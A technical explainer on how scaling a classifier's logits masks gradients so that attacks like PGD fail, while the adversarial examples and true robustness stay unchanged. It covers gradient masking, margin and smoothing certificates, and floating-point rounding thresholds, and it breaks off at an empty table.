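# How scaling a classifier's logits can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks

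## How do gradient attacks find adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers test how well a classifier withstands such inputs by attacking it. Most of their attacks follow a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel changes. Logit scaling multiplies a classifier's final scores by one positive number. This doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but it can reduce the gradient to zero, which makes the attack fail even though all the adversarial examples still exist.

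### Logits, softmax and the decision

A classifier with K classes ends in a layer that produces K numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K, and its decision is the class with the largest logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed range. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and fox.

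| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

The classifier predicts "cat". The margin m is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which here is 3 − 1 = 2. Once an attacker pushes the margin below zero, the classifier is wrong.

The last column uses the temperature T, a number by which some methods divide all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 spreads the probability more evenly, while a temperature of 0.5 concentrates it and raises the probability of "cat" to 0.980. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying every logit by a scale factor α = 1/T.

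### What an attack has to find, and what its failure means

Given an input x that a classifier gets right, an adversarial example is usually defined as any permitted input within a distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong (see, for instance, Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). For images, distance is most often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, written ℓ∞. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a typical limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, so each pixel can change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The assumption is that a change this small cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

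Robustness is the absence of adversarial examples. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) defines a network f as robust at x, with true label y, if and only if f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x. There are too many such x′ to check one by one. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 784 pixels. Even if an attacker could only lower each pixel by ε, raise it by ε or leave it alone, there would be 3^784 candidates, a number with 375 digits.

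Researchers can't check every possible perturbation, so they run an attack and measure how often it succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a related measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack makes the classifier get wrong. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 900, the robust accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 33%.

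A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples, and the bound can be very loose. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 77% under a weak one-step attack with ε = 8/255, but 0% under a many-step attack with the same ε. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 71%, so the weak attack had moved some misclassified images into the right class.

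A defender has to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker needs only one that does. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore call robustness a "negative goal". A failed attack is not by itself evidence that no adversarial example exists. Random trials help little, since a system that fails on one in a billion inputs will almost certainly pass a million random tests. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist, but Carlini and colleagues noted that they often apply only to networks designed with the proof in mind.

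### Following the gradient

An attacker who wants to change the decision cannot follow the decision itself. It stays "cat" for almost every tiny change to the picture and then jumps, so it has no slope to climb. The attacker needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is also what most classifiers are built to minimise in training:

L(x, y) = −log p_y

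Here p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. For the cat picture, the loss is −log 0.844, or 0.17. If an attack moved the logits to 1.9, 2.1 and 0, the loss would rise to 0.86 and the classifier would choose "dog".

The loss is only a proxy for the classifier's decision. With three classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct decision because the correct class has more than half the probability. A loss above log 3 (1.10) guarantees a wrong decision. Between these values, the decision depends on how the other two classes split the remaining probability.

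The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇_x L, has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means darkening it does. An attacker with full access to the network can compute all the entries in one backward pass of backpropagation, the procedure also used for training.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

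x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full allowance ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. For small changes η, the loss is roughly L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i η_i, where g_i is the gradient's entry for pixel i. If each η_i must lie between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every η_i equals ε times the sign of g_i, which raises the loss by roughly ε Σ_i |g_i|. Even a pixel with a tiny entry should move the full ε, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move.

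Small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across the pixels. In a linear model with 784 pixels and weights averaging 0.05 in size, a change of 0.1 per pixel can shift a score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.9, nearly twice the margin in the cat example. For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the exact worst input within the limit in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to such a model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

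Deep networks are not linear, and a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it further out. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
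2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step size s in the direction of its entry's sign.
4. Project: put any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then check the decision.

In one line, with Π for the projection and x_t for the point after t steps:

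x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + s · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

With ε = 0.03 and s = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 in three steps if its gradient entry stays positive. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If the entry turns negative along the way, the attack reverses the pixel's direction, which FGSM cannot do.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. PGD is still the usual benchmark attack. But in their experiments the loss climbed steadily as PGD ran, so the results don't show that PGD works well on a network where the loss doesn't climb at all. Croce and Hein later traced many of PGD's failures to its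 fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### Why the gradient's size drops out, until it is zero

Taking the sign discards the size of each entry. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (0.8, −0.002, 0.00001). Its signs are (+1, −1, +1), so with s = 0.01 the pixels move by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. Dividing the whole gradient by a billion would not change these steps, because positive rescaling preserves a gradient's signs, as *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) observes in another setting. The corresponding attack for ordinary straight-line distance (ℓ2) divides the gradient by its length, according to *Prior Convictions* (2018), so it also discards the size but keeps the direction. A small gradient therefore need not be an obstacle to PGD.

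In exact arithmetic, shrinking the gradient's nonzero entries would not change their signs, so it would not affect PGD's steps. But a computer can round very small entries to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the corresponding pixels do not move. If only some entries round to zero, the attack works with the remaining pixels. If all of them do, x_{t+1} equals x_t, and PGD stays at its starting point however many rounds it runs. With a random start, it returns the image with some random noise added, which is rarely adversarial. The evaluation then reports a high robust accuracy, with no error or warning. The ℓ2 version also fails when the gradient is zero, because a zero vector has no direction.

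### What different attackers can see

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and all its parameters and can therefore compute gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks that need less than this by the information they use. A score-based attack uses only the logits or probabilities that the classifier returns, typically to estimate the gradient from how they change between queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final class. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the target, which often misclassifies them too.

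Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret. A white-box attacker can do everything that attackers with less access can, so a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as theirs. When it does worse than an attack that doesn't use the gradient, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that something is wrong with the gradient.

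### Gradient masking

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) called this condition "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They used the term for defences that construct a model which "does not have useful gradients", for example by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example. They also showed that an attacker can get around such defences by training a substitute network on labels obtained by querying the defended model, computing gradients on the substitute, and using the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

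OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which an image classifier switches from outputting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" to outputting only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so an attack has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still labels as "cat" every altered airplane image that it labeled "cat" before the switch.

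*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) broadened the term "gradient masking" to cover any gradient that is useless to an attack because it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) coined the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. The paper examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

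Gradient masking can occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports it in ordinarily trained networks that read the marks on ballot papers, where numerical error had turned the gradients into zeros. It is therefore more useful to define gradient masking broadly, as a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

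Gradients can be masked in many ways. Athalye and colleagues found that some defences add randomness at test time, so a gradient computed on one run is unreliable on the next. Others feed an input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. Goodfellow describes a staircase function that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters the network. The rounding hardly alters the picture, but the function's slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the original pixels.

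Logit scaling is among the simplest ways to hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks. It takes one multiplication after the last layer, with no randomness, extra components or retraining. Croce and Hein point out that a large enough factor brings p_y, the probability of the correct class, so close to 1 that finite-precision arithmetic rounds the cross-entropy gradient to exactly zero.

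## What does multiplying the logits change, and what does it leave alone?

Logit scaling multiplies a trained classifier's logits z_1 to z_K by a positive constant α, which is the same for every class and every input. With α = 100, the cat photograph's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0, and "cat" still has the largest logit.

### Decisions and adversarial examples

The general proof takes two lines:

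1. If α > 0, then z_i ≥ z_j exactly when αz_i ≥ αz_j, for every pair of classes i and j.
2. So the class with the largest logit before the multiplication also has the largest one after it: argmax(αz) = argmax(z).

The factor has to be positive. With α = 0 all classes tie, and with a negative α the ranking reverses.

The proof holds for every input, including every altered image an attacker might try. Whether an image x′ is an adversarial example depends only on its distance from x and the class the classifier gives it, and α affects neither. The original and scaled classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples within any distance ε of x. They also have the same accuracy on unaltered images and the same true robust accuracy.

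The smallest adversarial perturbation is the same too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, define it as the shortest δ for which some wrong class catches up with the correct class c:

max_{l≠c} z_l(x + δ) ≥ z_c(x + δ)

Multiplying both sides by α rules no δ in or out, so the shortest one stays the shortest.

An attacker can therefore search for adversarial examples on a rescaled copy of the network, and any that fool the copy will also fool the original. This isn't guaranteed for examples transferred from a substitute network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a rescaled copy to test GAIRAT, a training method that weights examples by how close they lie to a class boundary. Its attack multiplies the logits by 10 during the search for adversarial images. The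 final test uses the unscaled logits, though scaling them would not change the result.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it has minor exceptions on a computer. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, logits above about 3.4 × 10^38 become infinity, and rounding can make two almost equal logits tie. If a program reads the class from the rounded probabilities instead of the logits, a very small α can make all the classes tie. Scaling by a power of two avoids rounding the logits, as long as they stay within the format's range.

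### The last layer's biases

The last layer usually computes z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before it, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases, one per class. To build the factor into the network, one has to multiply both:

αz = (αW)h + αb

Scaling the weights but not the biases produces a different classifier. For example, a classifier with a single input x and two logits, z_1 = 2x and z_2 = 1, chooses class 1 when 2x > 1. Its boundary is at x = 0.5, so it puts x = 0.3 in class 2. Multiplying only the weights by 10 gives z_1 = 20x and z_2 = 1, which moves the boundary to 0.05 and puts x = 0.3 in class 1. Multiplying the bias by 10 as well gives z_2 = 10 and returns the boundary to 0.5.

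Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for a linear two-class model with score w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. At x = 0.3, this distance is 0.4/2 = 0.2 for the original model and still 4/20 = 0.2 after both w and b are multiplied by 10. If only w is multiplied by 10, the boundary moves to the other side of x and the distance becomes 5/20 = 0.25.

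Scaling the weights by α but not the biases turns the logit gap between classes i and j into α(w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j), where w_i is the row of W for class i. If the two biases differ, this can change the gap's sign, and so which class scores higher. An experimenter who forgets to scale the biases is therefore comparing two different classifiers, and a difference in robust accuracy may have nothing to do with gradients. It is safer to leave the layer unchanged and multiply its output by α.

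### Guarantees based on the margin

The margin grows with α, so one might expect a guarantee based on the margin to improve. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give such a guarantee, but they divide the margin by the network's Lipschitz constant L. This is a limit on how far the logits can move when the input moves:

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Lengths here are ℓ2 lengths. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the logits move by at most L‖δ‖. The margin shrinks fastest when the correct logit falls and its closest rival rises by the same amount, and it then loses √2 times the length of the move. So no perturbation shorter than the following radius can change the decision:

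R = m / (√2 L)

Scaling turns the margin into αm. It also makes the logits move α times as far for the same change of input, so L becomes αL and the two factors cancel:

αm / (√2 αL) = m / (√2 L)

If the cat photograph's margin of 2 comes from a network with L = 10, the radius is 2/14.1, or 0.14. With α = 100, it is 200/1,414, still 0.14. Anyone who scales the logits but keeps the old L would get a radius of 14, which is 100 times too large.

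*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same cancellation for a temperature T and concludes that dividing a finished network's logits by T cannot improve its robustness. The cancellation also holds for other distance measures. In the general formula in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), only the constant √2 changes, becoming 2 for ℓ∞.

A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues note that a standard network can have a much larger margin than a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, yet its margin can fall to zero over a far shorter distance. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that enlarging the logit margin during training need not move the boundary away from the input, for instance when the outputs vary rapidly near the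 boundary. Logit scaling is the extreme case because it can make the margin arbitrarily large without moving the boundary at all.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) used the cancellation to show that networks restricted to L = 1 can have complex decision boundaries, contrary to a common belief. Any conventional network of the kind they consider has a finite L, and dividing its logits by L gives a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same decisions. As a demonstration, they trained a network restricted to L = 1 to fit randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy.

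These guarantees are often weak in practice because researchers use an upper bound on L, whose exact value is too hard to compute for a large network. For one conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times larger than the true constant, which makes the guaranteed radius about 40 times smaller than the true constant would give. Scaling multiplies the bound and the true constant by the same α, so their ratio doesn't change and the guarantee becomes neither weaker nor stronger.

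### Guarantees based on random noise

Randomised smoothing instead gets its guarantees from a new classifier that runs the original, or base, classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and combines the results. How it combines them determines whether α matters.

Cohen and colleagues count decisions. If the base classifier returns the most common class on a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below the following radius changes the smoothed classifier's decision:

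R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the noise strength and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The logits affect the smoothed classifier and its guarantee only through the base classifier's decisions, so both are the same for every α.

*MACER* (2020) describes a "soft" version that averages softmax probabilities instead of counting decisions. The formula for the radius is the same, with average probabilities in place of p_A and p_B, but the result now depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies, and the cat logit minus the dog logit is 1, 1 and −10. Two of the three decisions are "cat". The probabilities of "cat" are 0.73, 0.73 and almost 0, which average to 0.49, so the soft version chooses "dog". Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the average to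 0.67, so the soft version chooses "cat". The scaling changes the smoothed classifier's decision without changing any of the base classifier's, because the averaging comes after the softmax. As α grows, the soft version approaches the one that counts decisions.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) also bases its guarantee on average scores, so the decisions alone don't determine it.

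This dependence can be useful. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) took a trained model and searched 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50 (α from 100 down to 0.02) for the one with the largest guaranteed radius. A large α widens the gap between the average probabilities, but it can also make individual results vary more, which makes an average over a finite number of noisy copies less certain. On CIFAR-10, their method raised the share of images with a correct decision and a guaranteed radius of at least 1.0 from 29.9% to 32.4%. Temperature accounts for only part of this gain, since they also tried alternatives to the softmax and used a different statistical bound. The gain is consistent with the invariance proof because each temperature defines a different smoothed classifier.

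### What does change

The table follows the cat photograph through three scale factors, again taking L = 10 for the unscaled network.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | cat | cat | cat |
| Guaranteed radius m/(√2 L) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Margin | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.391 | 0.844 | 0.999999998 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.000000002 |
| Passes a 90% confidence rule | no | no | yes |

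The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit would change none of these rows. Multiplying the logits scales those differences.

The probabilities matter to anyone who uses them to measure certainty. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for poor calibration, divides all the logits by the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate set of labelled images. Chiron and colleagues tried different factors on a trained network with L = 1 and found the best calibration at α of about 1.85. Smaller factors left the network underconfident, and larger ones made it overconfident.

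Scaling can also change decisions that use a confidence threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines this for guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, and tests whether a model gives the same label to different wordings of the same text. Temperature scaling can't create or remove a disagreement if the threshold is 0.5, because with two classes the model then simply picks the larger logit. It can if the threshold is 0.9, which requires a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2. With α = 10, an original gap of 0.22 is enough.

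The invariance proof doesn't cover a classifier that rejects inputs when its confidence is low. Suppose a two-class classifier labels an adversarial image "dog" with 60% confidence. A 90% threshold would reject the image, but multiplying the logits by α = 10 raises the confidence to 98%, so the image is accepted. The defender can restore the old behaviour by converting the threshold to match α. With three or more classes, generally no single new threshold does this, because the confidence also depends on how the other logits are spread.

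The loss gradient also changes, which changes the result of any attack that depends on the gradient's numerical value. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied one model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. The model's true robust accuracy stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from the attack.

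### A factor that varies with the input

The proof compares the logits of one input at a time, so the factor can vary between inputs. If all the logits of each input x are multiplied by the same positive factor s(x), the classifier's decisions and adversarial examples stay the same.

The gradients behave differently. A constant α multiplies the gradient of each logit by α and leaves its direction alone. With s(x), the product rule adds a second term:

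∇(s z_i) = s ∇z_i + z_i ∇s

The same holds for the margin, whose gradient becomes s∇m + m∇s. Suppose m = 2, s = 1 and, for two pixels, ∇m = (−1, 0.5). To lower the margin, an attacker should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. But if ∇s = (1, 0), the gradient of the scaled margin is (−1, 0.5) + 2 · (1, 0) = (1, 0.5), and an attacker who follows it darkens both. Darkening each pixel by 0.01 raises the original margin by 0.005. The scaled margin still falls by about 0.015 because s shrinks, so the attack appears to be making progress.

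The extra term m∇s disappears at the decision boundary, where m is zero, so it distorts the attacker's gradient most where the margin is large. A white-box attacker can avoid it by attacking z instead of s(x)z, or by treating s as a constant when computing the gradient. The margin guarantee is also best computed from z, because the Lipschitz constant of s(x)z depends on how fast s varies. The guarantee still applies to the scaled classifier, since its decisions are identical.

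*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random positive factor for each query. The decisions stay the same, but the scores that an outside attacker sees fluctuate from one query to the next.

### Scaling during training

A factor in the training loss can change a network's decisions, because it changes the gradients that set the weights. Béthune and colleagues show that with L fixed at 1, a larger factor favours accuracy and a smaller one favours robustness. Chiron and colleagues compared scaling the logits after training with changing the limit on L during training, which has the same effect as a factor in the loss. Networks trained under different limits were best calibrated at L of about 32, whereas a factor of 1.85 worked best for the finished network with L = 1. They attribute the difference mainly to accuracy, because the network trained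 with L = 32 classified much better than the one trained with L = 1, and scaling after training could not have produced that improvement.

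## Why does the attacker's gradient vanish when the logits are large?

Multiplying a trained network's logits by α has two opposite effects on the attacker's gradient. Each logit changes α times as fast when a pixel changes, which enlarges the gradient in proportion to α. But on a correctly classified image, the probability of the correct class also moves closer to 1, which makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the logits. This second effect shrinks the gradient exponentially in α, so the gradient eventually approaches zero as α grows.

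### The gradient at scale α

With y as the correct class, the scaled classifier's cross-entropy loss is

CE(αz, y) = −αz_y + log Σ_j exp(αz_j)

Its gradient with respect to the input follows in three steps:

1. The term −αz_y contributes −α∇z_y.
2. The logarithm contributes α Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, where p_j = exp(αz_j) / Σ_k exp(αz_k) is the probability of class j at scale α.
3. The probabilities sum to 1, so −α∇z_y equals −α Σ_j p_j ∇z_y. Adding the two contributions cancels the part for j = y and leaves only the wrong classes:

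∇CE(αz, y) = α Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each wrong class i contributes to the gradient the direction in which its logit rises fastest relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the probability of class i. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula, then rearranges it so that the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, has the weight α(1 − p_y).

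The weights are small whenever the correct class is well ahead. The denominator of p_i contains exp(αz_y), so

p_i ≤ exp(αz_i) / exp(αz_y) = exp(−α(z_y − z_i)) ≤ exp(−αm)

With K classes, the length of the whole gradient is therefore at most α(K − 1)exp(−αm) times the length of the longest ∇(z_i − z_y). For any image with a positive margin m, this bound goes to zero as α grows.

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) writes the gradient as a product of an error signal, the factor α and the Jacobian, which is a table of how fast each unscaled logit changes with each pixel. The error signal is the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct class's probability. For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, it is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) at α = 1. At α = 10 it shrinks to about (−2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴), and multiplying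 by 10 offsets little of that decrease.

The error signal shrinks in this way for any number of classes. Its length is always between 1 and 1.42 times 1 − p_y, the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong classes. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of √(K/(K − 1)) · (1 − p_y) for K classes. The upper bound is √2 · (1 − p_y), because the squares of the wrong classes' probabilities add up to at most the square of their sum.

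With two classes, the formula becomes exact:

‖∇CE(αz, y)‖ = α / (1 + e^{αm}) · ‖∇m‖

As α rises from zero, the factor α / (1 + e^{αm}) grows to a peak and then shrinks. Its derivative is zero when 1 + e^{αm} = αm · e^{αm}, which puts the peak at αm ≈ 1.28, where the classifier is 78% confident. Yu and colleagues' formula for the best rescaling gives the same value for two classes. Beyond the peak, the exponential grows faster than α, and each further increase of 2.3 in αm cuts the wrong class's probability roughly tenfold. The peak shifts when there are more classes, and with ten classes and nine equally strong rivals, it lies at αm ≈ 2.10.

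### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has one input x and two logits, z_1 = 2 − x and z_2 = x − 2. The correct class is 1, and the image to attack is x = 0. The margin m = z_1 − z_2 = 4 − 2x is 4 at x = 0 and falls by 2 for each unit increase in x, reaching 0 at the decision boundary, x = 2.

| α | αm | Confidence | Factor α/(1 + e^{αm}) | Gradient size | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
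| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 |
| 100 | 400 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 2 |

The distance in the last column is the margin divided by the size of its gradient. Croce and Hein use this ratio to estimate how far an image lies from the boundary. As in the margin guarantees, α cancels because it multiplies both the margin and its gradient. At α = 100 the ratio is 400/200 instead of 4/2. α doesn't cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, which falls by 170 orders of magnitude even though the adversarial examples don't move.

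### The shape of the loss surface

The two-class loss is log(1 + e^{−αm}). Here are its values along the line from the image to the boundary and beyond:

| x | Margin | Loss at α = 1 | Loss at α = 10 | Loss at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.127 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
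| 2.1 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 2.127 | 20 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.127 | 20 | 200 |

At α = 1 the loss rises gradually all the way, so an attacker at x = 0 has a slope to follow. At α = 100 the loss is nearly flat almost up to the boundary and rises steeply after it. Past the boundary, the loss is close to α times −m, the amount by which the wrong class leads. As α grows, the loss divided by α approaches max(0, −m), which is exactly zero wherever the classifier is right. With K classes, the divided loss is never more than (log K)/α above this limit.

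A curved strip joins the floor to the ramp. If the strip is the region where the slope is between 1% and 99% of its final value, it runs from αm = 4.6 to αm = −4.6. Its width in x is 4.6/α, which is 4.6 at α = 1, 0.46 at α = 10 and 0.046 at α = 100. The starting point is 2 away from the boundary, so among these three values it lies inside the strip only at α = 1.

A real network's margin doesn't fall in a straight line, but the same factor α/(1 + e^{αm}) applies at each point of a two-class network, and the strip around its boundary also narrows in proportion to 1/α. The loss at the boundary is 0.693 at every scale, so an attack that has reached the boundary can continue easily. The attack has difficulty getting there from points where the loss is nearly zero and almost flat.

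### What exact arithmetic would allow

In exact arithmetic, scaling the logits never makes the gradient exactly zero. With two classes, it multiplies the loss gradient by a positive number, so FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD, which use only the gradient's signs, would take the same steps at α = 100 as at α = 1. In the example, signed steps of 0.1 would reach the boundary after 20 steps at any scale.

With three or more classes, α affects the signs of the gradient's entries because it changes the weight of each rival class. In the cat photograph, the weight of "dog" relative to "fox" is e^α, which is 2.7 at α = 1, 7.4 at α = 2 and about 22,000 at α = 10. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the dog logit by 1 and lowers the fox logit by 5, both relative to the cat logit. At α = 1, the pixel's gradient entry has the sign of 2.7 × 1 − 5, which is negative, so the attack darkens the pixel. At α = 2, it has the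 sign of 7.4 × 1 − 5, which is positive, so the attack brightens it.

This change doesn't necessarily hurt the attack. As α grows, the runner-up's weight becomes much larger than all the others, and the gradient's direction approaches the one that reduces the margin fastest. The margin determines whether the image is misclassified, so with exact arithmetic, a large α would turn cross-entropy PGD into an attack on the margin. Rounding causes the failures of signed attacks at large α.

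### Where rounding begins to matter

Most neural-network calculations use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits and a limited range of exponents. Each of these two limits sets a threshold for αm that follows from the definition of the format.

To prevent overflow, a carefully written program subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. For a correctly classified image with two classes, the denominator of the softmax is then 1 + e^{−αm}. The next 32-bit number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and the computer rounds any sum up to halfway between them down to 1. The denominator therefore becomes exactly 1 when e^{−αm} is at most 2⁻²⁴, which means αm is at least 24 · log 2 ≈ 16.6. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and its entry in the error signal, p_y − 1, is exactly 0.

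The wrong class's probability, about e^{−αm}, is still a perfectly good number at this point, because a floating-point format has far finer steps near 0 than near 1. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish at 16.6, but it loses a term. Instead of α Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), the computer calculates

α Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

An attack that follows this truncated gradient tries to raise the other classes' logits without accounting for its effect on the correct class's logit. Suppose an image has two pixels, the logit for the correct class, cat, has gradient (3, 0), and the dog logit has gradient (1, 1). The attack should follow (1, 1) − (3, 0) = (−2, 1), which means darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in this way lowers the unscaled margin by 0.03. The truncated gradient is (1, 1), so the attack instead brightens both pixels by 0.01, which raises the margin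 by 0.01.

How much the missing term matters depends on the network. In the worked example, one logit is the negative of the other, so the missing term points in the same direction as the remaining one. Losing it halves the gradient but doesn't change its sign, and PGD still works at α = 5 and α = 10, even though αm is 20 and 40 respectively.

The limit on the exponent's range takes effect at larger αm. The smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶. Below it are the subnormal numbers, which lose digits as they get smaller and end at 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Some hardware and software settings replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time, in which case e^{−αm} becomes zero from αm = 126 · log 2 ≈ 87.3. Otherwise, it becomes zero when it reaches half the smallest subnormal number, at αm = 150 · log 2 ≈ 104.0. This underflow makes the entire error signal zero, and multiplying the result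 by α afterwards can't restore it.

The same calculation gives the thresholds for other formats:

| Format | Correct class's probability rounds to 1 | Wrong class underflows, without subnormals | Wrong class underflows, with subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
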